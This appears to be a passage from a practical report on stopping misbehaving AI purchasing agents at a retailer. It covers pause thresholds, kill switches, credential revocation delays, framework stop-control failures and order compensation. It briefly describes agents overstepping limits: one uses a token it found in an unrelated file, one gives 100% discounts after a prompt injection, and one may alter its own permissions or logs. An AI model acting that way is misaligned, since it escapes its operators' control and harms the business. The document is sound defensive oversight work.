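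People can also overreact to an agent's errors. Tomašev and colleagues note that trust in automation is fragile and that people may quickly withdraw it after an unexpected error. After the agent fills a warehouse with shampoo, buyers might insist on approving its orders for years. Written conditions for restoring its authority would help prevent this. Weber and Taneja require a demoted agent to meet the promotion conditions again and get a new sign-off. For the shampoo supplier, buyers could complete the 3,000 reviews in about eight days.

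## Deciding when to pause, restrict or revoke

Late on Friday night, the retailer's duty engineer gets an alarm showing that spending with the shampoo supplier has jumped. The cause could be a promotion or a fault in the agent. A buyer would need three hours to find out which, and the agent is still placing orders, so the engineer has to choose a response before anyone knows the cause.

### Six responses, from mild to severe

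| Response | Example at the retailer | What keeps running |
|---|---|---|
| Lower a limit | Hold orders above one and a half times the usual quantity, instead of three times | Nearly all orders |
| Require approval | Send every order for this supplier to a buyer | All orders, but more slowly |
| Block one tool or supplier | Refuse all orders to this supplier | Orders to the other 299 suppliers |
| Pause new work | Accept no new orders from the agent | Jobs the agent has already started |
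| Revoke all credentials | Withdraw every key the agent holds, so that no system accepts its requests | Other agents |
| Stop every agent of that kind | Do the same to all agents with the same model and instructions | Agents of other kinds |

Milder responses are easier to reverse. A buyer can raise a limit again in a minute, but if it revokes the agent's credentials, engineers have to issue new ones and reconnect each system.

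The right response also depends on what has gone wrong. An ordinary mistake, such as the pack fault, often affects only one kind of order. The retailer can block the supplier or require approval for orders from it, and let the agent keep ordering bread.

If the shops' stock figures stop updating, the agent will order from old numbers even if it is working correctly. Revoking its credentials would not fix the problem, because a replacement agent would read the same numbers. The retailer should pause every order that depends on those figures, including any that other agents or ordinary programs place.

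Pausing the agent doesn't stop a thief from using its stolen credential on another computer, so the security team has to revoke the credential. If nobody has tampered with the agent, it can resume work with a new one.

An agent that acts outside its task calls for a stronger response. PocketOS's programming agent, for example, used a token it had found in an unrelated file. Blocking only that token would have left any others the agent could find. It is safer to revoke all of the agent's credentials and keep its records for an investigation. If the model or the instructions might be the cause, other agents that share them could do the same thing, so the deployer should stop those too. AI developers sometimes pause access to a whole model. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how the company paused internal access to a model built for long tasks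 after it failed in ways that earlier tests had missed.

### Acting before the cause is known

The engineer should pause the agent's orders if the loss expected during the check is greater than the cost of the pause:

P(fault) × hourly loss × hours needed to check > cost of pausing

Suppose the engineer puts the chance of a fault at 30%. A fault would add $27,500 of excess orders an hour, so the expected loss over three hours is 0.30 × $27,500 × 3, or $24,750. Pausing this supplier's orders would cost about $5,000 in late deliveries and lost sales, so the engineer should pause them. Doing so makes sense if the chance of a fault is above about 6%, or $5,000 ÷ ($27,500 × 3). Pausing the whole agent would cost $40,000, so it would make sense only if the chance were above about 48%.

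This calculation treats all the excess orders as lost. If the retailer recovered 70% of their value, the expected loss would fall to $7,425, which still justifies pausing the supplier. At that recovery rate, pausing the whole agent wouldn't be worthwhile even if the fault were certain, because three hours of the fault would cost only about $25,000. But nobody knows at 11 p.m. how many orders the supplier will agree to cancel, so counting the full amount is more cautious.

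The time needed to check should include the wait for someone to start. If the buyer starts checking at 8 a.m. and finishes at 11 a.m., the agent has 12 hours to place wrong orders, and the expected loss is $99,000. A pause during that time may cost very little. If the supplier collects its orders at noon, an order released at 11 a.m. arrives no later than it would have without the pause. The engineer can therefore pause the supplier's orders immediately and decide shortly before noon whether to extend the pause.

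The retailer can estimate the probability of a fault from its past alarms. If real faults affect a single supplier twice a year, and the retailer's 300 supplier charts produce nearly one false alarm a day, fewer than 1% of alarms are real. The expected loss over three hours is then under $500, and the engineer should check before pausing anything. Better monitoring makes it reasonable to act sooner. With the higher alarm threshold, there might be only four false alarms a year, so a third of alarms would be real and an immediate pause would be justified.

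### When to skip the calculation

The security team should revoke a leaked credential without estimating anything first. The rule for pausing assumes that losses build up steadily, but a thief might do nothing for a week and then spend as much as the limits allow. The keys stolen from Railway's customers show how expensive a leak can be, and replacing a key usually costs far less if the retailer has prepared for it.

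Operators should also act immediately when there are signs that an attacker is steering the agent. Anthony (2026), in *ServiceNow says AI agent kill switches need business context*, reports an example from Bhakti Pitre, a vice president at the software company ServiceNow. An agent is allowed to give discounts of up to 10%, but after a prompt injection it gives 100%. Pitre would "pull the plug" on this agent, whereas one that stopped producing results might need only a pause and an investigation. A cap in the sales system could have blocked the 100% discounts, but stopping the agent would still be right because the attacker could try something the cap didn't cover.

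The calculation is also unsuitable in a few other cases:

- The agent tries to change its own permissions or logs, so the retailer can no longer rely on the evidence.
- Someone could be injured.
- Most of the harm would fall on outsiders, such as a bakery whose orders the agent keeps cancelling.
- The loss could bankrupt the company, even if it is unlikely.

### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

Trading firms faced these decisions long before AI agents existed. On 1 August 2012, an ordinary program at the US broker Knight Capital sent millions of unwanted orders to the stock market in 45 minutes. Knight lost more than $460 million, or over $10 million a minute, according to the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) order *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013). The firm settled without admitting or denying the SEC's findings.

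The program split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to the market. A technician had failed to copy new code to one of the program's eight servers. The old code on that server did not register when an order had been filled, so it kept trading. It made more than 4 million trades while trying to fill 212 small customer orders.

An internal system sent Knight's staff 97 emails about the error between about 8:01 a.m. and the market's opening at 9:30, but Knight had not designed these messages as alerts and staff generally didn't read them. When trading began, senior staff saw a large volume of shares building up in an account with a $2 million limit. At that morning's average pace, the account would have passed this limit within a second. But Knight had not linked the limit to any control that could stop orders, and the monitoring screen did not display it.

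Knight's technicians also had no clear guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system. They looked for the cause while the program kept trading. In one attempted repair, they removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working correctly, which caused the same fault on those servers.

Under the rule for pausing, letting the system trade during a ten-minute check would have meant an expected loss of about $5 million, even with only a 5% chance of a fault. The staff lacked the information for this calculation because they could not quickly tell where the shares in the account had come from. An automatic limit would have worked without that information. Knight already had such limits elsewhere, in one of its trading groups, where certain strategies shut down automatically when they passed a profit-and-loss limit.

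The SEC's market access rule, adopted in 2010, already required brokers to have controls to block orders that exceeded set credit or capital limits, or that looked mistaken or duplicated. Knight agreed to pay $12 million in what the SEC (2013) called its first enforcement action under that rule. Knight's case shows that such a rule is of little use if nobody checks that the controls can stop an order. In its own compliance review, Knight had concluded that it met the requirements, but it had not considered what would happen if this program malfunctioned.

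European Union rules that took effect in 2018, Delegated Regulation 2017/589, required firms that trade by algorithm to have a "kill functionality" that could immediately cancel any or all of their unexecuted orders. Firms also had to be able to identify the algorithm and the trader, desk or client behind each order. A firm needs that information to stop one faulty algorithm without stopping the rest.

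### Writing triggers in advance

With a written trigger, the duty engineer doesn't have to work all this out at night. The trigger specifies what to measure, the threshold for action, the response, who may act without approval, and how quickly to act. The retailer's list might look like this.

| Measure | Threshold | Response | Who may act alone | Time allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spending with one supplier | The chart's running sum passes $8,000 | Pause that supplier's orders | The purchasing system | At once, with an engineer's review within 30 minutes |
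| Spending across the company | The chart's running sum passes $60,000 | Pause the supplier responsible, or all orders if nobody can identify it | Duty engineer | 15 minutes to answer, then an hour to find the supplier |
| Age of the stock figures | Two hours | Pause orders that depend on them | The purchasing system | At once |
| Errors in the daily sample | Four | Require approval for the affected orders | Head of purchasing or a deputy | The same day |
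| Leaks of the agent's key | Any sign that someone else has it | Revoke the key | Anyone on the security team | Five minutes |
| Use of other keys | One attempt to use a key that nobody gave the agent | Revoke all the agent's credentials | Anyone on the security team | Five minutes |
| Agents acting outside their task | Two with the same model and instructions | Stop every agent of that kind | Head of security or a deputy | 15 minutes |

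Most of these triggers measure what the agent does rather than why. In October 2011, Knight lost nearly $7.5 million when one of its trading desks mistakenly used test data in live trading. The SEC criticised the firm for making only changes that would prevent that particular error. If the retailer responded to the pack fault by adding a trigger for wrong pack sizes, that trigger would miss an agent that ordered 12 times too much for some other reason. A trigger based on spending would catch both errors.

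The people on the list need permission to stop the agent without consulting the head of purchasing. During a real fault, an hour spent trying to reach that person adds $27,500 of excess orders, whereas pausing one supplier unnecessarily costs $5,000. Managers should not blame anyone for a false stop that followed the written rules, or the next person will hesitate to stop the agent. Restarting is less urgent and can require the owner's agreement.

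Each trigger also needs a time for reviewing whether to lift the pause. Without one, shops could run short of shampoo for days because everyone assumes that someone else is investigating.

### Automatic and human triggers

An automatic trigger acts within seconds. A person takes longer but can recognise an innocent explanation, such as a promotion, which the trigger can't. The table compares three arrangements for the shampoo supplier over a year with two real faults and four false alarms. We assume the engineer needs half an hour to answer an alarm and decide, and recognises three of the four false alarms. A false stop costs $5,000 if it lasts three hours, or about $830 if the engineer ends it after half an hour.

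| Arrangement | Excess orders between alarm and pause | Cost of false stops |
|---|---|---|
| The system pauses orders for three hours | Almost none | $20,000 |
| The engineer decides whether to pause | $27,500 | $5,000 |
| The system pauses orders, and the engineer decides whether to resume | Almost none | $7,500 |

The combined arrangement is cheapest, even if the retailer recovers 70% of the excess orders. That recovery would reduce the cost of waiting for the engineer to $13,250, including the one false stop, and make waiting cheaper than an automatic pause that nobody reviewed. These figures apply only if someone answers the phone. If nobody does until Monday morning, an automatic pause prevents most of the loss.

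The engineer might also overlook the pack size and resume orders during a real fault. The retailer could therefore require a buyer to check a few of the orders against the supplier's catalogue first.

OpenAI uses a similar combination for its long-running model. A monitor reviews the whole course of the model's work, and can pause the session and alert the user to examine it.

Automatically pausing the whole agent is harder to justify, because each three-hour false stop costs $40,000. It would also let an outsider who could make the stock figures look wrong stop every shop's orders without touching the agent. For company-wide alarms, the system could automatically hold only unusually large orders and let the engineer decide whether to pause the whole agent.

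Even an automatic trigger may act too late to stop some orders. OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring*, a guide for developers who use its models, warns that an action may finish before its monitor identifies a concern, and that successfully registering a pause does not confirm that the work has stopped. During the pack fault, each minute between the alarm and the last order adds about $460 of excess orders. The retailer should therefore measure its response time from the alarm to the last order, not to the moment someone pressed the button.

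### The argument over kill switches

A kill switch is a prepared way to stop an agent quickly from outside it. In May 2024, news outlets reported that 16 AI companies had agreed to build one into their systems, but Hemingway (2026) points out in *Should organisations build their own AI kill switches?* that the published commitments never use the phrase. The companies had promised not to develop or deploy a model at all if they could not keep its risks below certain thresholds, which would not help a retailer whose agent is already running.

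The best argument for a single switch is that people can use it before they know what is wrong. An engineer who suspects an attack may not know which tools the attacker controls, and blocking them one at a time gives the attacker time to use the others. A single switch is also easier to remember and practise using. Most of the leaders in NewCore's survey had no such switch.

Critics argue that an on/off switch is too crude. Pitre says a kill switch is "not just a button" and that a company needs to know which business processes depend on an agent before stopping it. ServiceNow sells software that maps those processes and adjusts agents' permissions, so it benefits if customers accept this argument. Smith (2026), in *Why kill switches won't contain AI incidents*, goes further and declares the kill switch dead. Hemingway, on a personal blog, thinks organisations should build a stop mechanism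 but finds the name "kill switch" misleading. None of them measures how kill switches or the alternatives perform in real incidents.

Being able to pause one supplier, rather than only stop the whole agent, reduces the retailer's expected cost by $19,750. Stopping the whole agent would cost $40,000, which a 30% chance of a fault would not justify, so without the milder option the engineer would leave it running during the check, with an expected loss of $24,750. Pausing one supplier costs $5,000. With written triggers, choosing among several responses should take minutes. Each hour of delay adds $8,250 to the expected loss, so the choice would have to take more than two hours to cancel out the benefit.

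This advantage disappears if the engineer can't tell which supplier, tool or credential is involved. The retailer therefore also needs a way to stop the agent completely, and its staff should be able to use it without trying milder responses first. Someone should work out beforehand which processes depend on the agent. This information helps in setting the triggers, and if a key has leaked, searching for everything that relies on it before revoking it gives the thief more time.

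Stopping an agent completely can also cause harm. Hemingway stresses the EU AI Act's requirement that systems halt in a safe state, and the same precaution makes sense for the ordering agent. If the engineer stops the agent after it has cancelled a bread order with one bakery but before it has placed the replacement with another, the shop gets no bread. Unless there are signs of an attack, the purchasing system could refuse new jobs but let the agent finish any replacement it has already started, within the usual limits.

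## Cutting off access and confirming that work has stopped

Suppose that on Friday night, before anyone has paused the shampoo orders, the security team finds that the ordering agent has used a key nobody gave it. Under the retailer's rules, the team must revoke all the agent's credentials. At 11:15 p.m. the team shuts down the agent's program and revokes its main key. Over the next half hour, the supplier still receives eight faulty orders.

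### What a shutdown leaves running

Neither shutting down the program nor revoking the key reliably stops the work in this table. Shutting down the program ends only the copy on that computer, and the hosting system may start a new one automatically. Revoking the key blocks only requests that use it, and only in systems that check whether it is still valid.

| What remains | Example at the retailer | How to stop it |
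|---|---|---|
| Queued orders | The purchasing system accepted an order at 11:10 but sends orders to this supplier only every half hour | Hold the queue |
| Scheduled jobs | The agent set up a job that reorders toiletries at 2 a.m. every night | Delete the job |
| Credentials passed to other agents | A sub-agent has its own token for buying shampoo | Revoke that token too |
| Cached permissions | The purchasing system checked the key at 11:14 and will not check it again for five minutes | Clear the stored answer or wait |
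| Accepted requests | The supplier confirmed an order at 11 p.m. and will pack it overnight | Ask the supplier to cancel |

Confirming a stop means having evidence that none of the agent's queued, delegated or running work can still take effect. The retailer needs this evidence before it starts repairs. Otherwise, a buyer might spend the night cancelling orders while the 2 a.m. job places new ones.

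### When a framework's own stop controls fail

An agent's own software can also keep running after someone tells it to stop. Many companies build agents with a framework, a ready-made code library that handles tool calls, approvals, cancellation and time limits. *Stop Means Stop* (Khan, 2026) tested whether six open-source frameworks hold back actions when a person pauses, rejects or cancels a run, or when its time runs out.

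The main tests used no AI model. For each control, Khan wrote a very small program with a fixed sequence of actions and logged the moment each action took effect. The tests looked for four failures:

- One action waits for approval, but another action from the same step goes ahead.
- The agent resumes after a pause and repeats an action it had already completed.
- The framework reports that it has cancelled the run, but an action takes effect afterwards.
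- The time limit expires, but an action takes effect afterwards.

| Framework | Another action runs during an approval pause | Action repeats on resuming | Action after cancellation | Action after timeout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LangGraph (Python) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| LangGraph.js | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Microsoft Agent Framework | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| LlamaIndex Workflows | Yes | No | Yes | No |
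| OpenAI Agents SDK | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| CrewAI | It has no approval before an action | Not tested | Yes | The action finishes late, and only then does the timeout appear |

The first failure could give one of the retailer's shops twice the bread it needs. Suppose the agent cancels an order with one bakery and places a replacement with another in the same step. The cancellation waits for a buyer's approval, but the replacement goes out immediately. If the buyer rejects the cancellation, both bakeries deliver. A faster response from the buyer would not prevent this, because the replacement goes out before the framework lets anyone respond.

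Khan also generated 1,000 random workflows for LangGraph, each with one approval. During the pause, all 577 actions in the same step as the approval went ahead, but none of the 694 actions that came in later steps or depended on the approval did. A deployer using LangGraph can therefore reduce the risk by putting the replacement order in a later step than the approval instead of the same one.

In the Python frameworks, the actions that occurred after cancellation came from tools running on separate threads, which Python cannot forcibly interrupt. Tools written to allow interruption stopped properly in the three Python frameworks where Khan tested them, but kept running in LangGraph.js.

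The differences between frameworks suggest that at least some of these failures are avoidable. Three frameworks save completed work, so they do not repeat it. The OpenAI Agents SDK does not allow a time limit on a tool it cannot interrupt. Khan also tested Temporal, a workflow engine that records the result of each finished step. Temporal did not repeat actions, but it showed the other three behaviours. However, its documentation does not promise that a pause in one branch will stop the others, and a Temporal task that regularly reported its progress received the cancellation and stopped. These results apply to particular 2026 releases, and later versions may behave differently.

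### How often the approval failure occurs

A second action can take effect during an approval pause only if the agent requests several actions at once. To see how often this happens, Khan had four AI models each attempt three tasks 100 times in the LangGraph framework. In 215 of the 1,200 runs, an action that should have waited took effect during the pause. This happened every time a model requested the actions together. GPT-4o accounted for 133 of these runs, Llama 3.3 70B for 56, Claude Sonnet 4.6 for 26 and a DeepSeek model for none.

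That is 18% of runs, but Khan chose tasks likely to trigger the problem. Ordinary benchmark tasks rarely met the conditions for it. On τ-bench, a set of simulated retail and airline customer-service tasks, GPT-4o and Claude produced 71 batches of tool calls that included an action needing approval. None of those batches also included a harmless lookup, the combination Khan was mainly studying. Nine of GPT-4o's 52 batches contained two or more actions that changed something, which is a more serious version of the problem. Claude always made such changes one at a time.

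Whether an agent requests several actions at once seems to depend heavily on the task. Khan gave GPT-4o five jobs that each involved two independent actions, such as releasing software and notifying people, and GPT-4o requested both at once in all 500 runs. An ordering agent may behave more like this than like a customer-service agent, since it places about 14 order lines a minute and most do not depend on one another.

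There is little evidence from real deployments. Khan found 13 reports of related failures in the public issue trackers of three projects. Six involved repeated actions and two involved cancellation. The other five involved approvals that ran in parallel, but none of those five described an unapproved action taking effect while someone was deciding. Users may not notice when an action does this, so the reports cannot be used to estimate how common it is.

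### A gate that keeps track of stopped runs

Khan's proposed repair, SoundGate, is an enforcement point outside the framework that also records which runs someone has stopped. Each action arrives with a label for its run and another for the action itself. SoundGate then applies four rules:

1. It holds an action that needs approval until somebody decides.
2. It refuses a rejected action even if the agent submits it again.
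3. It releases each action only once per run.
4. After someone cancels a run, it refuses everything else from that run.

With SoundGate in place, no action went through early in any of the 1,200 runs. In a separate test on 20 τ-bench tasks, SoundGate released all 20 legitimate changes and added about a millisecond to each.

These results hold only if every action that changes something goes through the gate. Connecting a tool to SoundGate takes about 22 lines of Python, but a company must find every tool that needs this code, and any tool it misses can bypass the gate. Khan also tested network restrictions on Linux that let tools reach only the gate, so that a forgotten tool produces an error instead of acting unseen. Tools that act by writing to shared files need other restrictions.

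Each order must also have its own action label and keep it when the agent retries. If the agent retries a shampoo order under a new label, SoundGate treats it as a different order and releases it again. If two separate orders share a label, SoundGate blocks the second. The retailer could build each label from the shop, product and delivery date, but it would then need a way to allow a legitimate second order for the same day.

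SoundGate cannot recall an action it has released, and it does not check whether an approval was sensible. If it breaks down, actions stop until it recovers, so the retailer needs a manual way to order bread.

### Confirming a stop across several systems

A gate at the retailer cannot show whether a supplier or another outside service still has unfinished work from the agent. Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents*, propose a way to confirm that work has stopped across all the systems involved. In their example, an agent has placed a message in a queue and reserved something with a provider. The operator receives a successful cancellation response, revokes the agent's token and sees the agent's program exit. All three observations are correct, but another program can still read the message and complete the reservation.

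Their procedure has five main steps:

1. Retire the authority. The system that issues permissions records that the agent's current authority has ended and grants nothing more under it. Work that already has permission can still go ahead at this point.
2. Find everything that depends on that authority. If a task also has valid permission from another source, it may continue, but only after the system explicitly switches it to that permission without widening what it may do.
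3. Block the old authority in every system that could still act on it. Each system records when its block began and lists the relevant actions it accepted before then.
4. Account for work in transit. Every message between systems has its own number, and the operator matches it to a record that the receiver accepted it, refused it or let it expire.
5. Report the result as stopped, not stopped or unknown.

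Step 4 matters because two systems can both correctly show no remaining work while a message is in transit between them. The operator must match each message sent with one received, not just compare totals, because a lost message and a duplicated one would cancel out.

In step 5, the result is "stopped" only if the operator has complete evidence from every system. If the operator knows of any work that can still act, the result is "not stopped". If evidence is missing, the result is "unknown", and waiting without new evidence does not change it.

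Zhu and Wang tested the procedure in 17 cases on a local system. In two cases, a worker program acknowledged a cancellation and then carried out an action it had already scheduled. Retiring the agent's authority without blocking it at the receiving system also let the action through. With the block in place, the receiving system refused the same action in both cases. It also refused the action after a restart and when another program tried to use out-of-date records. All 17 cases ended as the researchers expected, and a separate checking program rejected all 44 records they had deliberately falsified.

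The tests involved no real supplier or cloud service, and the actions were only entries in a file. The tests show that the procedure can work as designed, but not how well it would fit the systems that companies use. Zhu and Wang also prove mathematically that the procedure never reports that work has stopped when it has not, provided that the operator has a complete list of systems and each one enforces its block and reports accurately.

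Many suppliers would not meet those conditions. A small bakery that takes orders by email has no block to switch on, and if it doesn't reply, it may never have received the order or may already be baking. The procedure correctly reports "unknown" for such a supplier, perhaps until someone phones. Even "stopped" means only that nothing new can happen under the old authority. Orders that suppliers accepted earlier still stand until somebody cancels them.

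### How long each method takes

Each method of cutting off access takes effect after a different delay. The table uses invented settings for the retailer and assumes the security team uses only the method shown while the pack fault continues.

| Method | Setting that causes the delay | Longest delay | Excess orders in that time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revoke an OAuth token that the purchasing system checks with its issuer | The system stores each answer for five minutes | 5 minutes | $2,300 |
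| Revoke an OAuth token that the purchasing system checks by itself | Tokens last an hour | 60 minutes | $27,500 |
| Stop renewing a short-lived credential | Credentials last ten minutes | 10 minutes | $4,600 |
| Signal other services to end the agent's sessions | Services process signals within two minutes | 2 minutes | $900 |
| Disable the agent's identity | Existing sessions last eight hours | 8 hours | $220,000 |
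| Block the agent at the enforcement point | The system checks every request | Under a second | Almost none |

OAuth is a standard that lets one program use another with limited permission. The agent usually holds an access token, which it sends with each request, and may also hold a refresh token, which it uses to get new access tokens. After a token is revoked, its issuer stops accepting it, but some systems verify a token's signature and expiry date without contacting the issuer, so they accept a revoked token until it expires. The security team should also revoke the refresh token, or the agent may get another access token. As Zhu and Wang point out, revoking one token does not necessarily revoke others that the agent obtained with it, or stop jobs that a system has already accepted.

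Short-lived credentials end an agent's access even if the security team cannot reach the system the agent is using, because they expire on their own. After the team stops renewing a credential, the agent keeps access for half the credential's lifetime on average. A shorter lifetime reduces this delay but makes agents more dependent on the issuer. If credentials last 10 minutes and the issuer is down for 15, every agent that relies on that issuer loses access.

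A signal can end sessions in many services at once. The Continuous Access Evaluation Profile, one standard for this, defines messages such as a notice that a session is no longer valid. Services must subscribe to these messages and act on them, so a supplier's website that does neither will keep the agent signed in.

Disabling the identity stops new sign-ins wherever the retailer uses the same sign-in system. Existing sessions may continue, and a separate key that an engineer created directly in the purchasing system may still work. If the agent signs in with a buyer's identity, disabling it also locks out the buyer.

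The enforcement point is the fastest place to block the agent because it checks each new request, so there is no need to wait for a token to expire. But it covers only the routes that pass through it, and it cannot recall orders it has already released. The retailer should therefore block the agent there first and use the slower methods to close other routes.

A stop flag looks similar but offers less protection. *Four experiments in AI agent kill switches* (Hemingway, 2026) shows a simple version where the agent's program checks a setting outside the agent before each action. An action already under way finishes before the next check. In the sample code, the agent also keeps running if the setting is missing, although Hemingway recommends that controls stop the agent when they fail. A missing setting should stop the agent, and both the agent's program and the purchasing system should check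 the setting.

Companies often rely on the slower methods. Woollacott reports in *Over two-thirds of workers can’t identify actions taken by AI agents* that 49% of organisations disable identities or revoke tokens, and 42% shut down the agent's computing environment. Only 33% change access policies in real time, the method closest to a block at the enforcement point.

### How many companies can cut off an agent in one step

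Two-thirds of the 214 leaders in NewCore's November survey could not cut off an agent in one step. Zorz reports that shutting down an agent often means acting in several systems, because most of the companies use three or more sign-in methods and the same agent may have a different identity in each. Only a third of the companies limit an agent's permissions to its current task.

NewCore sponsored the survey and has an interest in this result because it sells identity security for employees and AI agents, according to *NewCore raises $66m to give AI agents an identity* (Dina, 2026). NewCore (2026) presents the findings as a sign that companies overestimate their control of agents. Even if the 214 leaders were a random sample, the two-in-three figure would have a margin of error of about six percentage points.

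The survey also found that one-step cut-off was more common where every agent had a named owner, though it cannot show which came first. NewCore's chief executive says this is because the owner's name is kept in the system that issues the agent's credentials, where people can also shut the agent down. If he is right, listing owners in a spreadsheet would not give the retailer one-step cut-off.

The leaders reported what they believed they could do, and Gather did not watch them do it. A leader could also answer yes because one button revokes every credential, even if queued orders would still go out. Fewer leaders may therefore be able to confirm that work has stopped than answered yes.

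In Okta's *Global CISO Insights 2026*, 26% of companies estimated that they could revoke a rogue agent's access within minutes and 55% within hours, while 5% said they could not identify or stop one at all. Okta sells identity software too. For the retailer, cutting off the agent after four hours instead of ten minutes would add about $105,000 of excess orders.

### A procedure that spares other agents

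When agents share a credential, revoking it to stop one can also stop others that are working properly. Help Net Security's *Who owns AI agent access?* reports that 43% of organisations run agents on shared or generic accounts, 36% give agents their own identities and 31% let them use a person's identity (some do more than one). According to the Cloud Security Alliance's *More than two thirds of organizations cannot clearly distinguish AI agent*, a third of organisations do not know how often they replace agents' credentials, so they may have little practice at doing it quickly.

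Suppose the retailer's ordering agent shares its key with two others. One sets prices, and the other answers suppliers' questions about deliveries. Neither places orders. Starting at 11:15 p.m., the security team could stop the ordering agent as follows:

1. Set the purchasing system to refuse any new order, change or cancellation made with the shared key. The other two agents can keep working because they do not need these actions.
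2. Revoke the key that nobody gave the agent, which may open systems that the first step does not cover. If the key belongs to a buyer, issue a new one.
3. Hold all the agent's orders that the purchasing system has not yet sent.
4. Save the agent's records, then shut down its program and sub-agents. Turn off automatic restarts and delete its scheduled jobs.
5. Give the pricing agent and the supplier-questions agent their own keys, and check that both can work with them.
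6. Revoke the shared key and all tokens that the ordering agent obtained with it, disable the agent's identity and end its sessions.
7. Try a harmless request with each old credential in every system that used to accept it. Repeat the test after the longest delay that the team expects.
8. Match every order to a record of what happened to it, and report the agent as stopped, not stopped or unknown.

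The procedure blocks the orders first so that the excess orders stop while the two useful agents keep their access. If the fifth step takes 40 minutes, revoking the shared key immediately would leave those agents without access for that time. Waiting to block the orders until the new keys are ready would add about $18,000 of excess orders.

During those 40 minutes, the shared key still opens the pricing system, so any copy of the ordering agent that is still running could change prices. The security team could reduce this risk by accepting price changes only from the computer that runs the pricing agent. If an outsider had stolen the key, the team should revoke it immediately and accept the interruption.

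The first step would be harder if another agent also placed orders with the shared key. The purchasing system would need some other way to tell the two agents' orders apart, such as checking which computer sent each request. If it had none, the team would have to pause both agents' orders until the second agent had its own key.

Between 6 p.m. and 11:15 p.m., the ordering agent placed about 4,375 order lines across all suppliers, so the retailer needs software to match them. For the 88 faulty shampoo orders, the records might show the following.

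| What happened | Orders | What the retailer does |
|---|---|---|
| The supplier accepted the order | 79 | Asks the supplier to cancel |
| The purchasing system still held the order | 5 | Deletes it |
| The supplier rejected the order | 3 | Nothing |
| The purchasing system sent the order but received no reply | 1 | Asks the supplier what happened |

The security team cannot yet confirm that the agent has stopped, because one order has received no reply. The retailer knows what happened to the 79 accepted orders, so they do not prevent confirmation. The team should report the result as unknown, keep every block in place and have a buyer call the supplier on Saturday morning. If the supplier has no record of the unanswered order, the buyer should ask for written confirmation that it will refuse the order if it arrives late. The team can then report the agent as stopped once every other order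 has a matching record and all the old credentials have failed their tests.

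## Reversing the damage, restoring service and rehearsing

Suppose nobody stops the pack fault until 6 p.m. on Monday. By then the agent has placed 1,200 faulty order lines in 72 hours, for $1.98 million of goods the shops don't need. Buyers can start repairs once the security team has evidence that no more of the agent's orders can go out.

### Undoing an action and compensating for it

Undoing an action restores the situation that existed before it. Compensating for it means taking a new action that makes up for some or all of its effects. Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, set three requirements for exact restoration:

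- a full record of the earlier state exists
- whoever is responsible can put that state back without anyone else's help
- no outsider has seen, received or acted on the change.

A mistaken edit to the retailer's own product catalogue can meet all three. A purchase order fails the last one as soon as the supplier receives it, so cancelling it is compensation, even if the supplier charges nothing.

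Restoring an old state can also destroy other people's work. In Waghmare and Sufi's tests, putting back a saved copy of a file erased what someone else had added after the agent's edit. If the retailer restored its purchasing records to 6 p.m. on Friday, it would lose its records of the 58,800 correct lines the agent had placed since then, but suppliers would still deliver both those orders and the faulty ones.

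Buyers therefore have to correct the orders one by one, or have a program do it. Database researchers developed a method for this called the saga, which splits a long job into steps and pairs each step with an action that compensates for it. *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (Perera, Hapuarachchi and colleagues, 2026) applies the method to agents, using a program that logs every tool call. If an agent books a flight and a hotel but cannot book a car, the program first retries and looks for an alternative. If both fail, it works backwards through the log and cancels the hotel and the flight, using the booking references it recorded. On complex problems, RAC was at least 1.5 times as fast as having a model plan the recovery, and used at most two-thirds as many tokens.

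The program by itself would not have fixed the retailer's orders, because it acts only when it detects an error, and every faulty shampoo order appeared to succeed. It also treats a tool as having no side effects if it has no compensation listed for that tool. The retailer should send such cases to a person instead. Each shop did need 12 bottles, so the right compensation is to reduce each order from 12 packs to one rather than cancel it.

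*Evidence-Guided Recovery for AI Agents with Ambiguous Tool Outcomes and Partial Execution* (2026) points out that compensation also needs its own permission and can fail. Tallam proposes that a rule authorising an action should also authorise its compensation. But cutting off the ordering agent's access stops it from cancelling orders as well as placing them. So the retailer needs a separate repair key that can reduce or cancel orders but never create them.

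The affected orders are easier to find if each one is linked to the data it was based on, as the survey *Always-On Agents* (2026) recommends. One search for the supplier's pack sizes would then list all 1,200 orders. The survey found a rollback mechanism of any kind in only 27 of the 435 works it covered, so a deployer will probably have to build its own.

### What cancellation and staged release save

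Suppose the supplier agrees to cancel anything ordered in the last 24 hours, even if it has already packed the goods. That removes $660,000 of the excess. The other $1.32 million arrives, and if the retailer resells it at a 40% loss, the fault costs $528,000 before storage. For a fault that lasts 72 hours:

loss = 40% × $27,500 × (72 − hours of orders that the retailer can still cancel)

Each hour that buyers delay sending cancellation requests costs $11,000, so a four-hour delay costs $44,000. They should start with the oldest orders that can still be cancelled, because those will become final first.

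The retailer could also delay or divide orders before the supplier acts on them. The table compares several arrangements for the same 72 hours.

| Arrangement | Excess that never arrives | Excess that arrives | Loss on resale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supplier cancels for 6 hours | $165,000 | $1.815 million | $726,000 |
| Supplier cancels for 24 hours | $660,000 | $1.32 million | $528,000 |
| Supplier cancels for 48 hours | $1.32 million | $660,000 | $264,000 |
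| Retailer holds each order for 24 hours, then supplier cancels for 24 | $1.32 million | $660,000 | $264,000 |
| Supplier cancels for 24 hours, and sends a third of any large order first | $1.62 million | $360,000 | $144,000 |

In the last arrangement, the supplier sends four of the 12 packs and waits for the shop to confirm that it wants the rest. *Tracking State Footprints* (2026) proposes a more general version, in which outside systems treat an agent's changes as tentative until someone confirms them. It raises the possibility of cancelling unconfirmed changes automatically after a time limit.

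If the retailer held every order for a day, shops would need an extra day's stock, worth $3.0 million, which would cost $300,000 a year to carry at 10%. The hold saves $264,000 per 72-hour fault, so it would pay for itself only if such faults happened more than once a year. It also wouldn't work for bread. Holding only this supplier's orders, normally $60,000 a day, would cost $6,000 a year, so the retailer could use a hold for suppliers that have recently changed their pack sizes.

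Selling the surplus quickly may not be the cheapest choice either. Shampoo keeps for years, and the shops would sell the extra bottles over the following 11 months. If storage and financing cost 2% of the goods' value a month, waiting would cost about $172,000, compared with $528,000 for selling quickly, provided the retailer has the space.

### Whether the retailer must honour the orders

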